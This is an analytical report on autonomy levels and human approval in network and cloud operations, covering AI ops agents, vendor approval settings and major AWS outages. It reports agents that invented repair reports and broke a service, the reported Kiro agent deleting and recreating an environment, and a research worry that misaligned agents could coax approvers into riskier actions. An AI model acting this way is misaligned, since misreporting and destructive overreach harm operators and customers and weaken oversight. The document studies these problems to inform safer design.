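In August, Le Maistre (2026), in *Telefónica is all in on autonomous networking*, described Spain's Telefónica as still working towards introducing level 4, although its Brazilian subsidiary had held a level 4 certificate for network planning since 2025. In July, Lam (2026), in *Lessons from DTW Ignite 2026 that will change the rules for OSS*, found that many carriers had trials that looked compelling under controlled conditions but couldn't move them to live networks.

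Roberto Kung of the French group Orange told IBM's researchers that it "doesn't make sense to force Level 4 everywhere", and that Orange chooses a level for each part of its network. The researchers found that many areas stop at level 3 because missing data or regulation would make the next step cost more than it returned. A carrier's low overall level can therefore reflect a deliberate choice as well as slow progress.

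### How TM Forum scores a function

TM Forum's tool is a questionnaire about one function, such as fault repair in the radio network. One sample question is whether the system collects fault data automatically. The four possible answers range from full automation to people using the system to collect the data themselves. In the two answers between, the system collects data under rules that people define or from a list that they select. The question counts for 5 percent of the total.

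Because the result is a weighted average, a high score for one activity can offset a low score for another. Suppose the five activities count equally. One carrier scores 2 for decisions, because engineers still make them all, and 4 for everything else. Its total is (4 + 4 + 4 + 2 + 4) ÷ 5 = 3.6. A second carrier scores 2 for awareness, because it needs people to help collect the data, and 4 for everything else. Its total is also 3.6, although its software makes the decisions and the first carrier's software only advises.

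An average across functions hides even more. The carriers' scores in Bain's analysis vary widely from one function to another:

| Function | Average score |
|---|---|
| Saving energy | 3.9 |
| Repairing faults | 2.7 |
| Changing equipment or its settings | 1.9 |

Saving energy mostly means switching transmitters off when few people are using them and on again when demand returns. A mistake there affects a small area and is quick to correct, whereas a faulty upgrade can disconnect a whole region. Caution may therefore partly explain the low score for changes, though Bain blames old systems and equipment from many makers. Carriers also have a strong reason to automate changes, since TM Forum attributes the overwhelming majority of outages to human error during changes.

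A high level doesn't guarantee a large benefit either. The Danish carrier TDC NET and the equipment maker Ericsson earned level 4 for a system that reduced the energy needed to send each gigabyte by about 5 percent, according to IBM's researchers.

Bain also reports that the average score rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7. Some of this rise could come from a change in what carriers tested. For example, if carriers tested only fault repair in the first year, scoring 2.6, and then split their tests evenly between fault repair, still at 2.6, and energy saving, at 3.9, the average would rise to 3.25 without any carrier improving. Thailand's AIS raised its validated score for radio faults from 3.2 to 3.8 in about a year, which is better evidence of progress.

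### Who checks the scores, and who gains from them

At first, carriers filled in the questionnaire themselves. In 2024, TM Forum acknowledged that the overall levels carriers reported didn't offer a true comparison, and began to standardise the questions. Since June 2025, carriers have been able to submit their answers for validation (TM Forum, *DTW Ignite*, 2025). Only evaluators who have completed TM Forum's training can submit them. Even so, in its March 2026 report, TM Forum found its tool too subjective and too general, and promised improvements.

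Validators have mostly checked evidence instead of observing the network in operation. In March 2026, TM Forum (2026) announced a partnership with a Chinese government research institute that would let carriers in China validate their levels through live network tests for the first time. Such a test could show whether software repairs a fault without help, whereas a carrier's documents may describe what the software can do rather than what engineers allow it to do.

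Equipment makers have helped to write the scale and profit when carriers move up it. Huawei supplied 17 of the named contributors to the 2024 guide, more than any other company. At the event where the first carriers received certificates, Huawei and TM Forum released a white paper on how to evaluate the levels (Huawei, 2024). One of DNB's level 4 certificates is based on an Ericsson product, according to TelecomTV's *DNB and Ericsson secure TM Forum's world-first validation of Level 4 autonomy*. IBM's consultants once graded customers on the company's own five levels, and IBM now has staff trained to assess carriers on TM Forum's scale.

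Nearly everyone involved gains from a high score. The carrier can advertise it, the equipment maker can sell the product behind it, and TM Forum can cite it as progress. These interests don't make the scores false. Equipment makers know best what their products can do, and carriers such as Orange and Telefónica also worked on the questions. A validated 4.0 is fairly good evidence that software makes most of the routine decisions in that one function, while a self-assessed level for a whole network is little more than an executive's impression.

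Carriers could answer the question more directly by publishing, for each type of action, how often the software acted without approval and how often staff had to reverse the result. According to TM Forum, some carriers think they could resolve 95 percent of faults without human intervention. If China Mobile did so in the Guangdong network that had 30,000 faults a month, engineers would still handle 1,500 a month, or about 50 a day. Those would probably be the hardest faults, and the engineers would no longer practice on the other 28,500.

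## AI operations agents and their approval settings

At most carriers, network repair software applies rules that engineers wrote for known faults. Cloud companies now sell AI agents that can also try to fix faults that no rule covers. A large language model reads the logs, decides what to do and runs the commands. Microsoft contrasts its Azure SRE Agent with a script, which does the same thing every time. The agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a server on one occasion and adding capacity on another.

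Operators can't list in advance everything an AI agent may do, so they need to know which of its actions will wait for their approval. Researchers have proposed new scales to describe this, while vendors mostly offer a few approval settings.

### A scale of task difficulty

*The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, a 2024 paper by Zhiyang Zhang, Fangkai Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and Nanjing University, shares its title with Kephart and Chess's 2003 paper and examines whether language models can make that vision a reality. It grades agents on five levels.

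| Level | What the agent can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Simple step following | Turn an explicit instruction into the right command | Run three copies of the catalogue service |
| 2. Deterministic task automation | Break a task into steps and carry them out | Bring the catalogue's response time below 300 milliseconds |
| 3. Proactive issue detection | Notice that the system is missing its targets | Report that the catalogue is using too much processor time |
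| 4. Automatic root cause analysis | Find out why | Trace the problem to a surge in traffic |
| 5. Full self-maintenance | Choose a repair and carry it out | Add copies of the catalogue until it meets its targets |

People specify the task at levels 1 and 2, and only the goals from level 3 up. The scale doesn't cover approval, and a higher level doesn't always mean more authority. A level 1 agent can change the live system, for example by restarting every copy of a service, while a level 3 agent may only raise an alarm. IBM's model had the opposite order, with the system advising at the third level and acting at the fourth.

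The researchers tested their agents on Sock Shop, a demonstration online shop built from small services such as the catalogue, orders and payment. Each service had its own agent, and a manager agent divided up larger tasks. All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. For levels 3 to 5, the researchers caused three kinds of problem, with three trials of each. They replaced the catalogue program with one that didn't work, used up all its processor time, or steadily increased the traffic. The agents' targets included keeping processor and memory use below 50 percent of each service's allocation.

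| Level | Passed, catalogue's own agent | Passed, manager and agents together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Not tested |
| 2 | 87% | 58% |
| 3 | 74% | 90% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 25% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that the agents had reached level 3, but they did not set a pass mark for each level. Few operators would leave a system unattended if it misjudged its own health in a quarter of checks. The samples were also small, and the 25 percent figure comes from only 12 repair attempts. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these 2024 results are useful as a baseline but a poor guide to current agents.

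In one trial, the researchers asked the agent to reduce the catalogue service's processor use. The agent lowered the service's processor time limit, and the service stopped working. An approver could easily have accepted that change, because it sounds like what the agent was asked to do.

The researchers also attributed four failures at level 5 to incorrect or missing reports, some of which the agent had invented. In three other cases the agent wrote a command but never applied it. An operator who only hears about changes afterwards, as at Sheridan's level 7, relies on the agent's reports. Measuring the system separately, as Microsoft's index service does after each change, would be safer than accepting the agent's account of whether a repair worked.

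### Levels named after the user's role

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, base their levels on the user's role rather than on task difficulty. They define autonomy as how far developers have designed an agent to work without the user's involvement. A very capable agent can therefore have little autonomy if it has to consult the user before every step. Their running example is an agent that researches an economics report, but the last column of the table applies their levels to an online shop.

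| User's role | Division of work | When the shop's checkout slows down |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | An engineer investigates and asks the agent to summarise a log |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and do the work, and the user can take over the agent's part | The agent searches the logs while the engineer tests the database |
| 3. Consultant | The agent plans and acts, but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | The agent asks whether speed or cost matters more this week |
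| 4. Approver | The agent contacts the user only if it gets stuck or needs a consequential action signed off | The agent finds the fault and asks before restarting the database |
| 5. Observer | The agent does everything, and the user has only a log and an emergency off switch | The engineer reads about the repair |

("Operator" here means a user who directs every step, not someone whose job is to run IT systems.)

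The level names can cause confusion. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares several such scales, includes one that names its levels after the AI's role. On that scale, the level 2 "consultant" is an AI that helps when someone calls on it, whereas Feng and colleagues' level 3 "consultant" is a person whom the agent asks for advice. Companies have nevertheless started to use Feng and colleagues' scale, which names its levels after the user's role. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for rating the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts it and calls for stricter governance at the higher levels.

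Approval comes halfway up Sheridan's scale but fourth out of five on Feng and colleagues' scale. The two scales differ in how much the approver sees. On Sheridan's scale, the person approves whatever decision is being made. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the person sees only the actions that someone has marked as needing approval, and the agent does everything else in a closed loop. An agent that asks before every change and one that asks only before deleting a database could both be at level 4, so the level means little without the list of actions that need approval.

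Feng and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. They also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and approve everything, and that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit this by gradually getting riskier actions approved.

For IT operations, the most useful distinction in "Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" is between autonomy and agency, which Sheridan's scale doesn't separate. Agency, as the paper uses the term, depends largely on the tools an agent can use. An agent that can use only a calculator has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision, but it can do very little harm. An agent with full access to a company's servers has far more agency, even if it asks for approval before each step.

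Feng and colleagues also propose a way to find an agent's level:

1. Choose a pass mark and run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it passes, it is at level 5.
2. If it fails, add a user who only approves or rejects actions. If it still fails, let the user give advice, and so on down the scale.
3. The agent's level is the one with the least human involvement at which it passes.

The Sock Shop agents worked without help, so their results can substitute for the first step. A single level would hide differences in how well the catalogue's agent handled each kind of task. With a pass mark of 80 percent, the agent would be at level 5 for simple commands (100 percent) and for tasks it had to break into steps (87 percent), but not for repairs (25 percent).

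The method has a more serious flaw. It partly measures competence, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate from autonomy. An agent that never asks anyone and often breaks things will fail the first round, and so get a lower autonomy rating than a careful agent that succeeds alone. The first agent is more dangerous to an IT department. The researchers want independent bodies to issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate with a given set of tools. The developer would have to renew the certificate if, for example, the agent gained a tool for changing databases. The certificate would be more useful if it also recorded what the agent does when a task is beyond its abilities.

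### Turbonomic: four settings for each action

IBM's Turbonomic belongs to an older generation of tools that adjust the resources of applications and virtual machines, but its settings are a useful comparison because they separate advice from action so clearly. IBM's *Reference* defines four main modes:

- Disabled: the software neither recommends nor performs the action.
- Recommended: it recommends the action, and someone carries it out with another tool.
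- Manual: it recommends the action, and someone can start it from within Turbonomic.
- Automated: it carries out the action by itself.

In IBM's Turbonomic, recommended mode is level 4 on Sheridan's scale and manual mode is level 5. The customer chooses the mode, but IBM sets some of the defaults. If an action would resize a Kubernetes application that another program already manages, Turbonomic by default only recommends it (IBM, 2024). The customer has to change the configuration before Turbonomic can resize the application, probably because the other program might reverse the change.

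Two requests on IBM's customer portal show what operators find missing, though each is a single anecdote and IBM has marked both as not under consideration. In IBM's *Modify Turbonomic recommendations / actions before I approve them* (2022), a user wanted to edit a proposal before approving it. This user would negotiate a smaller cut in resources with an application's owner, but could then only accept or reject Turbonomic's original figure. In IBM's *Need a way to see details of executed actions* (2025), a user had fully automated the movement of virtual machines between servers, and so no longer had to approve the moves but still had to justify them. When the owner of one machine demanded to know why it had moved, the user couldn't find the readings from before and after.

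### Azure SRE Agent: two defaults

Microsoft's June 2026 documentation describes two main modes for its agent. In Review mode, the agent investigates, proposes a repair and waits for someone to click Approve or Deny. Only users with the SRE Agent Administrator role can approve. In Autonomous mode, it acts at once and reports what it did, which is level 7 on Sheridan's scale. Microsoft also offers a read-only option for agents that should never change anything.

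In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval unless the customer adds separate controls.

The agent as a whole defaults to Review. Customers also write response plans, which tell the agent how to handle particular incidents, and scheduled tasks, and both default to Autonomous. The agent's own setting applies only where a plan or task has none. Microsoft recommends Review for incidents in production systems, so a customer who sets up a response plan for such incidents and doesn't change the default gets Autonomous instead.

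According to Microsoft's documentation from July 2025, the agent needed a customer's approval for any action it took on their behalf. By October, Microsoft was promoting the agent's ability to resolve incidents autonomously by following a team's runbooks, which are written procedures for known problems.

Microsoft advises customers to start in Review mode, watch the recommendations for two to four weeks, and then switch to Autonomous for the kinds of incident where they consistently approve the recommendations. This is more specific than Ganek and Corbi's condition that people should feel comfortable, but a few weeks of approvals are still weak evidence that the agent is reliable. If a fault occurs once a week, four weeks produce four recommendations. An agent that is right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance (0.5⁴) of getting all four right.

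Another problem with this advice is that the customer switches a type of incident to Autonomous, not a type of action. Microsoft's main argument for agents over scripts is that they adapt, so even if an administrator has approved four restarts, the agent may do something else the next time, and the record of good restarts would then have little relevance.

### AWS: approval for each change

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, recently renamed its DevOps Agent the AWS Ops Agent. When a monitoring or ticketing system detects an incident, the agent starts investigating automatically. According to AWS's *Working with DevOps Agent*, it then identifies a root cause and proposes a plan for fixing it. Nobody has to approve anything up to this point.

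According to AWS's description from December 2026, to make a change the agent first proposes the exact operation, the resource it would change and the steps for undoing it, and "nothing runs until you approve". The customer decides which actions are possible in each account and with each tool, and AWS adds its own limits. Before running the action, the agent checks that it is safe, and afterwards it confirms that the problem is gone.

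AWS enforces this through permissions as well as prompts. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, from the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, quotes the user guide, which describes the agent's role as a ceiling on what it can ever do and "not a standing grant". When an operator approves an operation, the agent gets a session limited to that operation, so it can't use approval to restart one server to delete another. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for changes that operators have approved, dates from June 2026.

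| Product | What may run without approval | Who decides | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Turbonomic | Any action set to automated | The customer, by type of action | Recommendation only, for resizing Kubernetes applications that another program manages |
| Azure SRE Agent | Investigation and messages; infrastructure changes in Autonomous mode | The customer, for each response plan or task | Review for the agent, Autonomous for response plans and scheduled tasks |
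| AWS Ops Agent | Investigation | The customer sets the permitted actions, then approves each change | Approval for every change |

On Feng and colleagues' scale, the AWS agent and the Azure agent in Review mode both make the user an approver, because they investigate on their own and ask only before making a change. Azure's Autonomous mode comes close to making the user an observer, but the agent still has to ask a person for temporary access when it lacks a permission.

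### How far operators let agents act

The settings a product offers don't show how many customers let AI agents act without approval. A survey by the vendor CloudBolt gives some indication. In it, 27 percent of respondents said they mostly automated cuts to live applications' resources, using tools of any kind. An AI agent that can run any command is riskier than a tool that adjusts one setting, so the share who let agents change production systems without approval may well be lower.

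*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) gives a more detailed account from inside AWS. It describes a team that runs the service behind Kiro, AWS's coding agent. At 2:33 one Sunday morning, an alarm reported that responses were stalling. Less than 14 minutes later, the team's triage agent had ruled out competing explanations, narrowed the cause to a bug or a capacity problem, and recommended what to do next. The on-call engineer read the summary, made the decision and typed one sentence.

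The agent only read data in 96.9 percent of its tool calls. The team could therefore require approval for just 31 calls in every 1,000, which is much more practical than checking them all. The figure comes from one team writing on its own product's blog, so it isn't evidence of what AWS's customers do. But the team still left the decision to an engineer in 2026, even though it had good reason to promote agents.

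The psychologists' experiments with software that selects actions also suggest that the engineer's role is harder than it sounds. An engineer reading a persuasive summary at 2:45 a.m. may struggle to notice what the agent left out.

### The Kiro interruption

Kiro had been at the centre of a dispute earlier that year. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an AWS system used by customers was interrupted for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to The Standard's summary, engineers had let Kiro make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

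The newspaper reported at least two such outages. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as an operator, and that no second person had to review their changes. A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

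In a published reply, Amazon attributed the interruption to user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The interruption affected only one service, a tool that shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions, and no customer had contacted the company about it. Amazon said the claim that a second event had affected AWS was entirely false. According to The Decoder, it had told the Financial Times that the second incident did not involve a customer-facing AWS service, so the two sides may have been counting different things.

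Amazon also said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it takes any action. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that users have to configure which actions it can take. But the engineer involved had broader permissions than expected, which Amazon called "a user access control issue, not an AI autonomy issue".

Amazon's account warrants some caution because the company sells Kiro. Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over later incidents at Amazon. It reports that an internal document first listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, but that this reference, according to CNBC, was removed before a meeting. Amazon said that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI was not the cause.

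The two accounts of the December interruption are mostly compatible, though. The agent may have chosen a destructive action, as the newspaper reported, and been able to carry it out only because someone's permissions were too broad, as Amazon replied. Amazon didn't explain in its statement whether Kiro asked for approval before deleting the environment. The engineer may have turned the prompts off or approved the plan without seeing what it involved, and in either case the default setting didn't protect the service.

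Amazon is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment by hand. But companies often give experienced staff more access than they need and rely on their judgement not to use the excess. An agent with an engineer's permissions has the same access but not the same judgement, so permissions that were tolerable for a person can be too broad for an agent.

### Why approval depends on permissions

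An approval prompt is part of the agent's software, and a user can switch it off, click through it or configure it badly. Permissions, however, are enforced by the system the agent is trying to change. If the agent's role doesn't allow it to delete a production environment, the deletion fails even if the user approves it.

Amazon's remedy was to make peer review mandatory for access to production systems, so an engineer can't get that access without a colleague's agreement. The AWS Ops Agent applies the same principle to single actions, because it gets permission for each one only through approval.

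Azure customers can get a similar effect by not giving an agent permanent permission to change their servers. The agent then has to request temporary access from a person for each change, even in Autonomous mode. This is slower, but the protection remains even if someone overlooks a default setting. If an agent has permanent permission, only Review mode stops it from acting alone, and an administrator who switches a response plan to Autonomous removes that protection.

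However, an agent that repairs servers needs permission to restart them, and that permission allows both a restart that ends an outage and one that interrupts service during the busiest hour of the year. For actions the agent needs every day, the company still has to rely on an attentive approver or on a quick way to detect and reverse mistakes.

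## The AWS outage of October 2025

Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, a database service run by AWS, became unreachable in the company's northern Virginia region. The software that managed DynamoDB's internet addresses had deleted them and couldn't put them back. Signal stopped working, Slack and Zoom had problems, and British taxpayers couldn't reach a government tax website, according to Gergely, in *What caused the large AWS outage?*

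AWS explained the failure three days later in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*. Craig Howard, an engineer on the DynamoDB team, gave more detail in a conference talk, and Kazuya's *AWS re:Invent 2025* provides a machine-generated transcript of it. Together, the two accounts give an unusually full record of what people had to do when a closed loop failed.

### How DynamoDB managed its addresses

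Programs refer to an internet service by name, and the Domain Name System (DNS) translates that name into the numerical address computers use to connect. If DNS has no address for the name, programs can't connect to the service, even if it is working.

DynamoDB has hundreds of load balancers in each region, which share out requests among its servers. The right share for each one changes as AWS adds servers or machines fail, so the service has to keep hundreds of thousands of DNS records up to date. Two programs did this without anyone's approval:

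- The Planner monitored the load balancers and regularly wrote a new plan, which listed them and gave each a share of the traffic.
- The Enactor applied the latest plan to the DNS records. Three copies ran in separate parts of the region, so that updates would continue if one failed.

Engineers could still request changes, such as more capacity, but according to Howard, software now made most of these requests too. This arrangement was at about level 8 on Sheridan's scale.

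### How the record became empty

DynamoDB has several names in each region, for different kinds of connection. To avoid confusion, an Enactor had to take a lock before changing the records for a name, while the others waited and tried again. Howard invented the plan numbers used in the steps below for the talk.

1. The first Enactor picked up plan 110, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and began applying it to each name in turn.
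2. It failed to get a lock several times in a row and fell far behind. Normally such delays would be spread evenly among the three.
3. The Planner kept writing new plans. A second Enactor picked up plan 145 and quickly applied it to every name.
4. The second Enactor then began a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
5. The first Enactor finally got the lock for the main regional name and replaced plan 145 with plan 110. It relied on its original check, which was now badly out of date.
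6. The clean-up deleted plan 110 because of its age, which left the main name with no addresses.

Engineers call this a race condition, because the result depends on the order in which two processes happen to finish.

The next plan should have fixed the problem almost immediately. But each update also had to record the plan in force, so that an operator could roll back to it later. There was now no plan in force, and the software couldn't handle the missing value. Both parts of the update had to succeed together, so the failure to save the rollback record also stopped the new addresses from being applied.

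Surfing Complexity's *AWS re:Invent talk on their Oct 25 incident* (2025) lists five features that combined to cause the failure: the spare Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback record. AWS had added each to make the system more reliable or easier to understand.

Human approval would probably not have prevented the outage. Plan 110 was sound when the Planner wrote it, and deleting a plan 35 versions out of date is routine, so an approver would have had no reason to reject the plan or its deletion. Tighter permissions, Amazon's remedy after the Kiro interruption that December, would not have helped, because the Enactors needed to delete old plans every day. A rule that no change may leave a name without addresses would have been more likely to prevent the outage.

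### Fourteen and a half hours of recovery

| Pacific time | Time since the start | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11:48 p.m. | 0 | DynamoDB's addresses disappear |
| 12:38 a.m. | 50 min | Engineers identify DNS as the source |
| 1:15 a.m. | 1 h 27 min | Temporary fixes reconnect some internal services and repair important tools |
| 2:25 a.m. | 2 h 37 min | Engineers finish restoring the addresses |
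| 4:14 a.m. | 4 h 26 min | Engineers limit incoming work and begin restarting the software that manages physical servers |
| 5:38 a.m. | 5 h 50 min | Engineers finish switching off the DNS automation in every region |
| 9:36 a.m. | 9 h 48 min | Engineers switch off automatic failover for load balancers |
| 1:50 p.m. | 14 h 2 min | Customers can start new virtual servers normally |
| 2:09 p.m. | 14 h 21 min | Engineers switch failover back on |
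| 2:20 p.m. | 14 h 32 min | The main disruption ends |

The team responsible for DynamoDB's DNS received hundreds of alarms. One identified the cause, but Howard said it took 15 minutes to find it among the others. According to the official timeline, the whole diagnosis took 50 minutes. The records had long random identifiers, which are fine for machines but hard for tired people to compare in the middle of the night. Many of the recovery tools also relied on the Enactor, the component that had broken, so the engineers repaired some tools before they restored the addresses by hand. Some customers then waited up to 15 minutes longer, because DNS servers temporarily cache the fact that a name has no address.

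By then the fault had spread to EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers. EC2's management software checks in with every physical server every few minutes, and those checks depended on DynamoDB. As the checks failed, the software lost its claim, or lease, on one physical server after another and could no longer start new virtual servers on them. Virtual servers already running carried on as normal.

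When DynamoDB came back, the management software tried to renew all the leases and got stuck. Suppose it can process 1,000 renewals a minute and each request expires after ten minutes. It would clear a queue of 5,000 in five minutes. With a queue of 50,000, every request it reached after the first ten minutes would already have expired, so it would keep adding replacements to the back of the queue without completing any more renewals.

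AWS had "no established operational recovery procedure" for this. Engineers tried several remedies for nearly two hours, then limited new work and restarted some of the management software. The restarts emptied its queues, and by 5:28 a.m. it had renewed every lease.

The recovery then caused a third problem. A backlog of network settings had built up, so new virtual servers started without working connections. Automatic health checks on AWS's load balancers alternated between failing and passing, even where the equipment was healthy, and each failure took equipment out of service. The extra work slowed the health checks, and the delays triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers stopped it at 9:36 by switching off the failover, which returned all the healthy equipment to service.

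A few customers of Redshift, an AWS data analysis service, waited much longer. Redshift's automation kept trying to replace servers when no replacements could start. Staff restored the last of these customers' systems at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 28 hours after the outage began.

### Switching the DNS automation off

AWS disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide, although only one region had failed. Howard said the engineers knew by then that a race condition had caused the failure but not exactly how it worked, and the same software ran in every region. They had validated a fix by 22 October, installed it in the first region by 24 October, and had the automation running again in all regions by 28 October. For up to eight days, DynamoDB's DNS management operated at level 1 on Sheridan's scale, where people make every change, instead of its usual level of about 8.

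During that time, AWS froze the records and mostly made no changes, rather than having people take over the Planner's work. It could do this because it installs new capacity weeks or months before it needs it. A service that had to adjust its addresses every hour couldn't have done the same. Even for DynamoDB the freeze carried some risk, since AWS uses DNS changes to steer traffic away from a failing part of a region.

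AWS treated the step down in autonomy as temporary. It promised more checks against incorrect DNS plans and, for load balancers, a limit on how much capacity a failover can remove. Howard's team also wants to split DynamoDB's DNS management into separate units, so that one bad update can't affect a whole region. These measures would restrict the automation, but AWS announced no plan to have people approve DNS changes.

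People were still needed to work out what had gone wrong. The engineers used Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant, to compare large log files from three systems. It picked out a failure that was an effect of the missing addresses, not their cause, but this narrowed the search enough for the engineers to find the sequence themselves. They also built a mathematical model of the system, which showed that the original design had been correct; small changes over the years had introduced the race.

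Howard raised the option that AWS could send routine changes through a slow channel and keep a fast one for emergencies, which might give people more time to intervene. Most new plans came from routine changes in capacity or traffic, which could safely take hours. With fewer plans, the race condition would never have appeared. But an emergency channel that AWS seldom uses may not work when it's needed.

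### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The same is true of people's skills. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic argument, based mainly on industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator is left with two duties, and automation makes both harder.

The operator's first duty is to monitor the automation. People can't keep watching for more than about half an hour when little happens on a display, so alarms have to monitor it for them. They also can't check a computer's decisions as it makes them, because it works faster and takes more into account than they do.

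The second duty is to take over when something goes wrong. This requires more skill than ordinary operation, but the operator has had less practice. The operator also lacks a feel for the current state of the plant. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get that feel.

Written procedures help, but they can't cover every failure. Bainbridge found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to think when the instructions don't cover a problem. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

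The AWS outage strongly supports the claim that automation leaves people the rarest and hardest tasks. Engineers had to repair a set of records that no Enactor could fix, then recover the server management software, for which no recovery procedure existed. The overlooked alarm also fits Bainbridge's warning that too many flashing red lights "will confuse rather than help".

There is much less evidence that the engineers had lost their skills. Neither AWS nor Howard mentions any loss of skill, though a company might not admit it in public. Howard said the team had more or less practised for stalled updates, and blamed the delays on the tools, identifiers and logs. Daily practice at changing DNS records might not have helped much with a fault nobody had seen before.

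The outage also differs from Bainbridge's cases because an operator with enough practice can run a chemical plant by hand for a while, but no amount of training would let people maintain hundreds of thousands of DNS records manually. The realistic alternative was to freeze the records, which resembles Bainbridge's advice to shut a process down automatically where that is simple and cheap.

Other incident records show a similar division of work between software and people. In *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, Nash (2024) found that people had to intervene in 75 percent of 189 software incidents that involved automation. The true share is probably lower, because companies seldom write up a fault that software fixed before anyone noticed. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers 156 incidents in services that run AI models. Automatic alerts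 caught about 74 percent of them before customers complained, but the fixes with the greatest effect remained largely manual.

According to *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), an AI system resolved familiar network faults about a hundred times faster than people did, which freed engineers to work on new kinds of failure.

### Whether people would do worse

Reliability engineers at Google accept Bainbridge's point about lost practice and recommend regular drills. They also argue that many of the company's services outgrew manual operation long ago and could not keep running without automation. When the main copy of one of Google's advertising databases had to move to another machine, for example, staff needed 30 to 90 minutes to switch to a spare. That would have been far too slow after the team moved the databases to Borg, which restarts programs as often as once or twice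 a week. Software now makes the switch in under 30 seconds in 95 percent of cases.

One switch a week for a year would cause 52 hours of downtime if each were done manually in an hour, but only 26 minutes if each were automated and took 30 seconds. Even if the automation also caused an outage as long as AWS's every year, the total would be about 15 hours. But this comparison makes automation look better than it is, because a manual switch interrupts one database at a time, whereas AWS's outage hit thousands of companies at once.

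Google's automation has failed badly too. One program was written to treat any machine with an unused first disk as empty and safe to wipe. Engineers had deliberately left that disk unused across a very large database cluster, and the program erased the whole cluster. Google avoided a permanent loss because it had other copies of the data.

Operator error can also cause a regional outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* describes a February 2017 outage of its storage service in northern Virginia, which began when an employee following an established procedure mistyped part of a command and removed more servers than intended. Recovery took 4 hours and 17 minutes, partly because AWS hadn't fully restarted the affected systems in its larger regions for many years. This is another example of Bainbridge's problem, although here a person caused the failure. AWS changed the tool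 so that it removes servers more slowly and cannot go below a safe minimum.

Czapiński and Wolafka (2019), in *Zero Touch Prod*, argue from their work at Google that automation is easier to correct than people are, because a company has to fix a program only once, while new employees can keep repeating an old mistake. They calculate that if each engineer has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a major outage, 14 engineers have a 1.4 percent chance of causing at least one, and 1,400 have a chance of about 75 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁴⁰⁰). By their estimate, ending unchecked manual changes could have prevented or reduced about 13 percent of the outages they considered, a worthwhile gain that still leaves most outages unaffected. Automation can also repeat a mistake in many places, as AWS found when it had to switch off the same faulty software in every region.

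Estimates of how often human error contributes to outages vary widely, partly because they count different things. *Threats of Human Error in a High-Performance Storage System* cites a survey of internet services that attributed at least 19 percent of failures to operator error and found that such errors took longer to detect and correct. In Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk's (2026) *Annual outage analysis 2026*, 92 percent of respondents thought human error had contributed at least slightly to their serious outages. The DynamoDB outage could count as a software failure, because no operator did anything wrong, or as human error, because programmers had introduced the race condition.

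Such percentages also don't account for how many changes people and software each make. If software made 99 percent of the changes and caused half the outages, people would cause 99 times as many outages per change. Even this comparison could mislead, since people may be left with the changes that are too difficult to automate.

A fair test would compare changes of the same type and difficulty made by people and by software. For each type, a company would need to publish how many changes each group made, how many caused an outage, how long each outage lasted and how many customers it affected. It would also need to count the faults that software repaired without help. AWS's two accounts don't include these figures, and at DynamoDB's scale there may be no manually operated service left to compare.

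Bainbridge's claim about skills is easier to test. A company could have some of its teams run a service by hand for a few hours each month, then give every team the same surprise failure in a realistic simulator and time the recovery. Psychologists have run similar experiments, but mostly with students. The difference in recovery times would show how much the practice helped. If the difference was small, the company would do better to spend the money on clearer alarms and on recovery tools that still work when the automation has failed.
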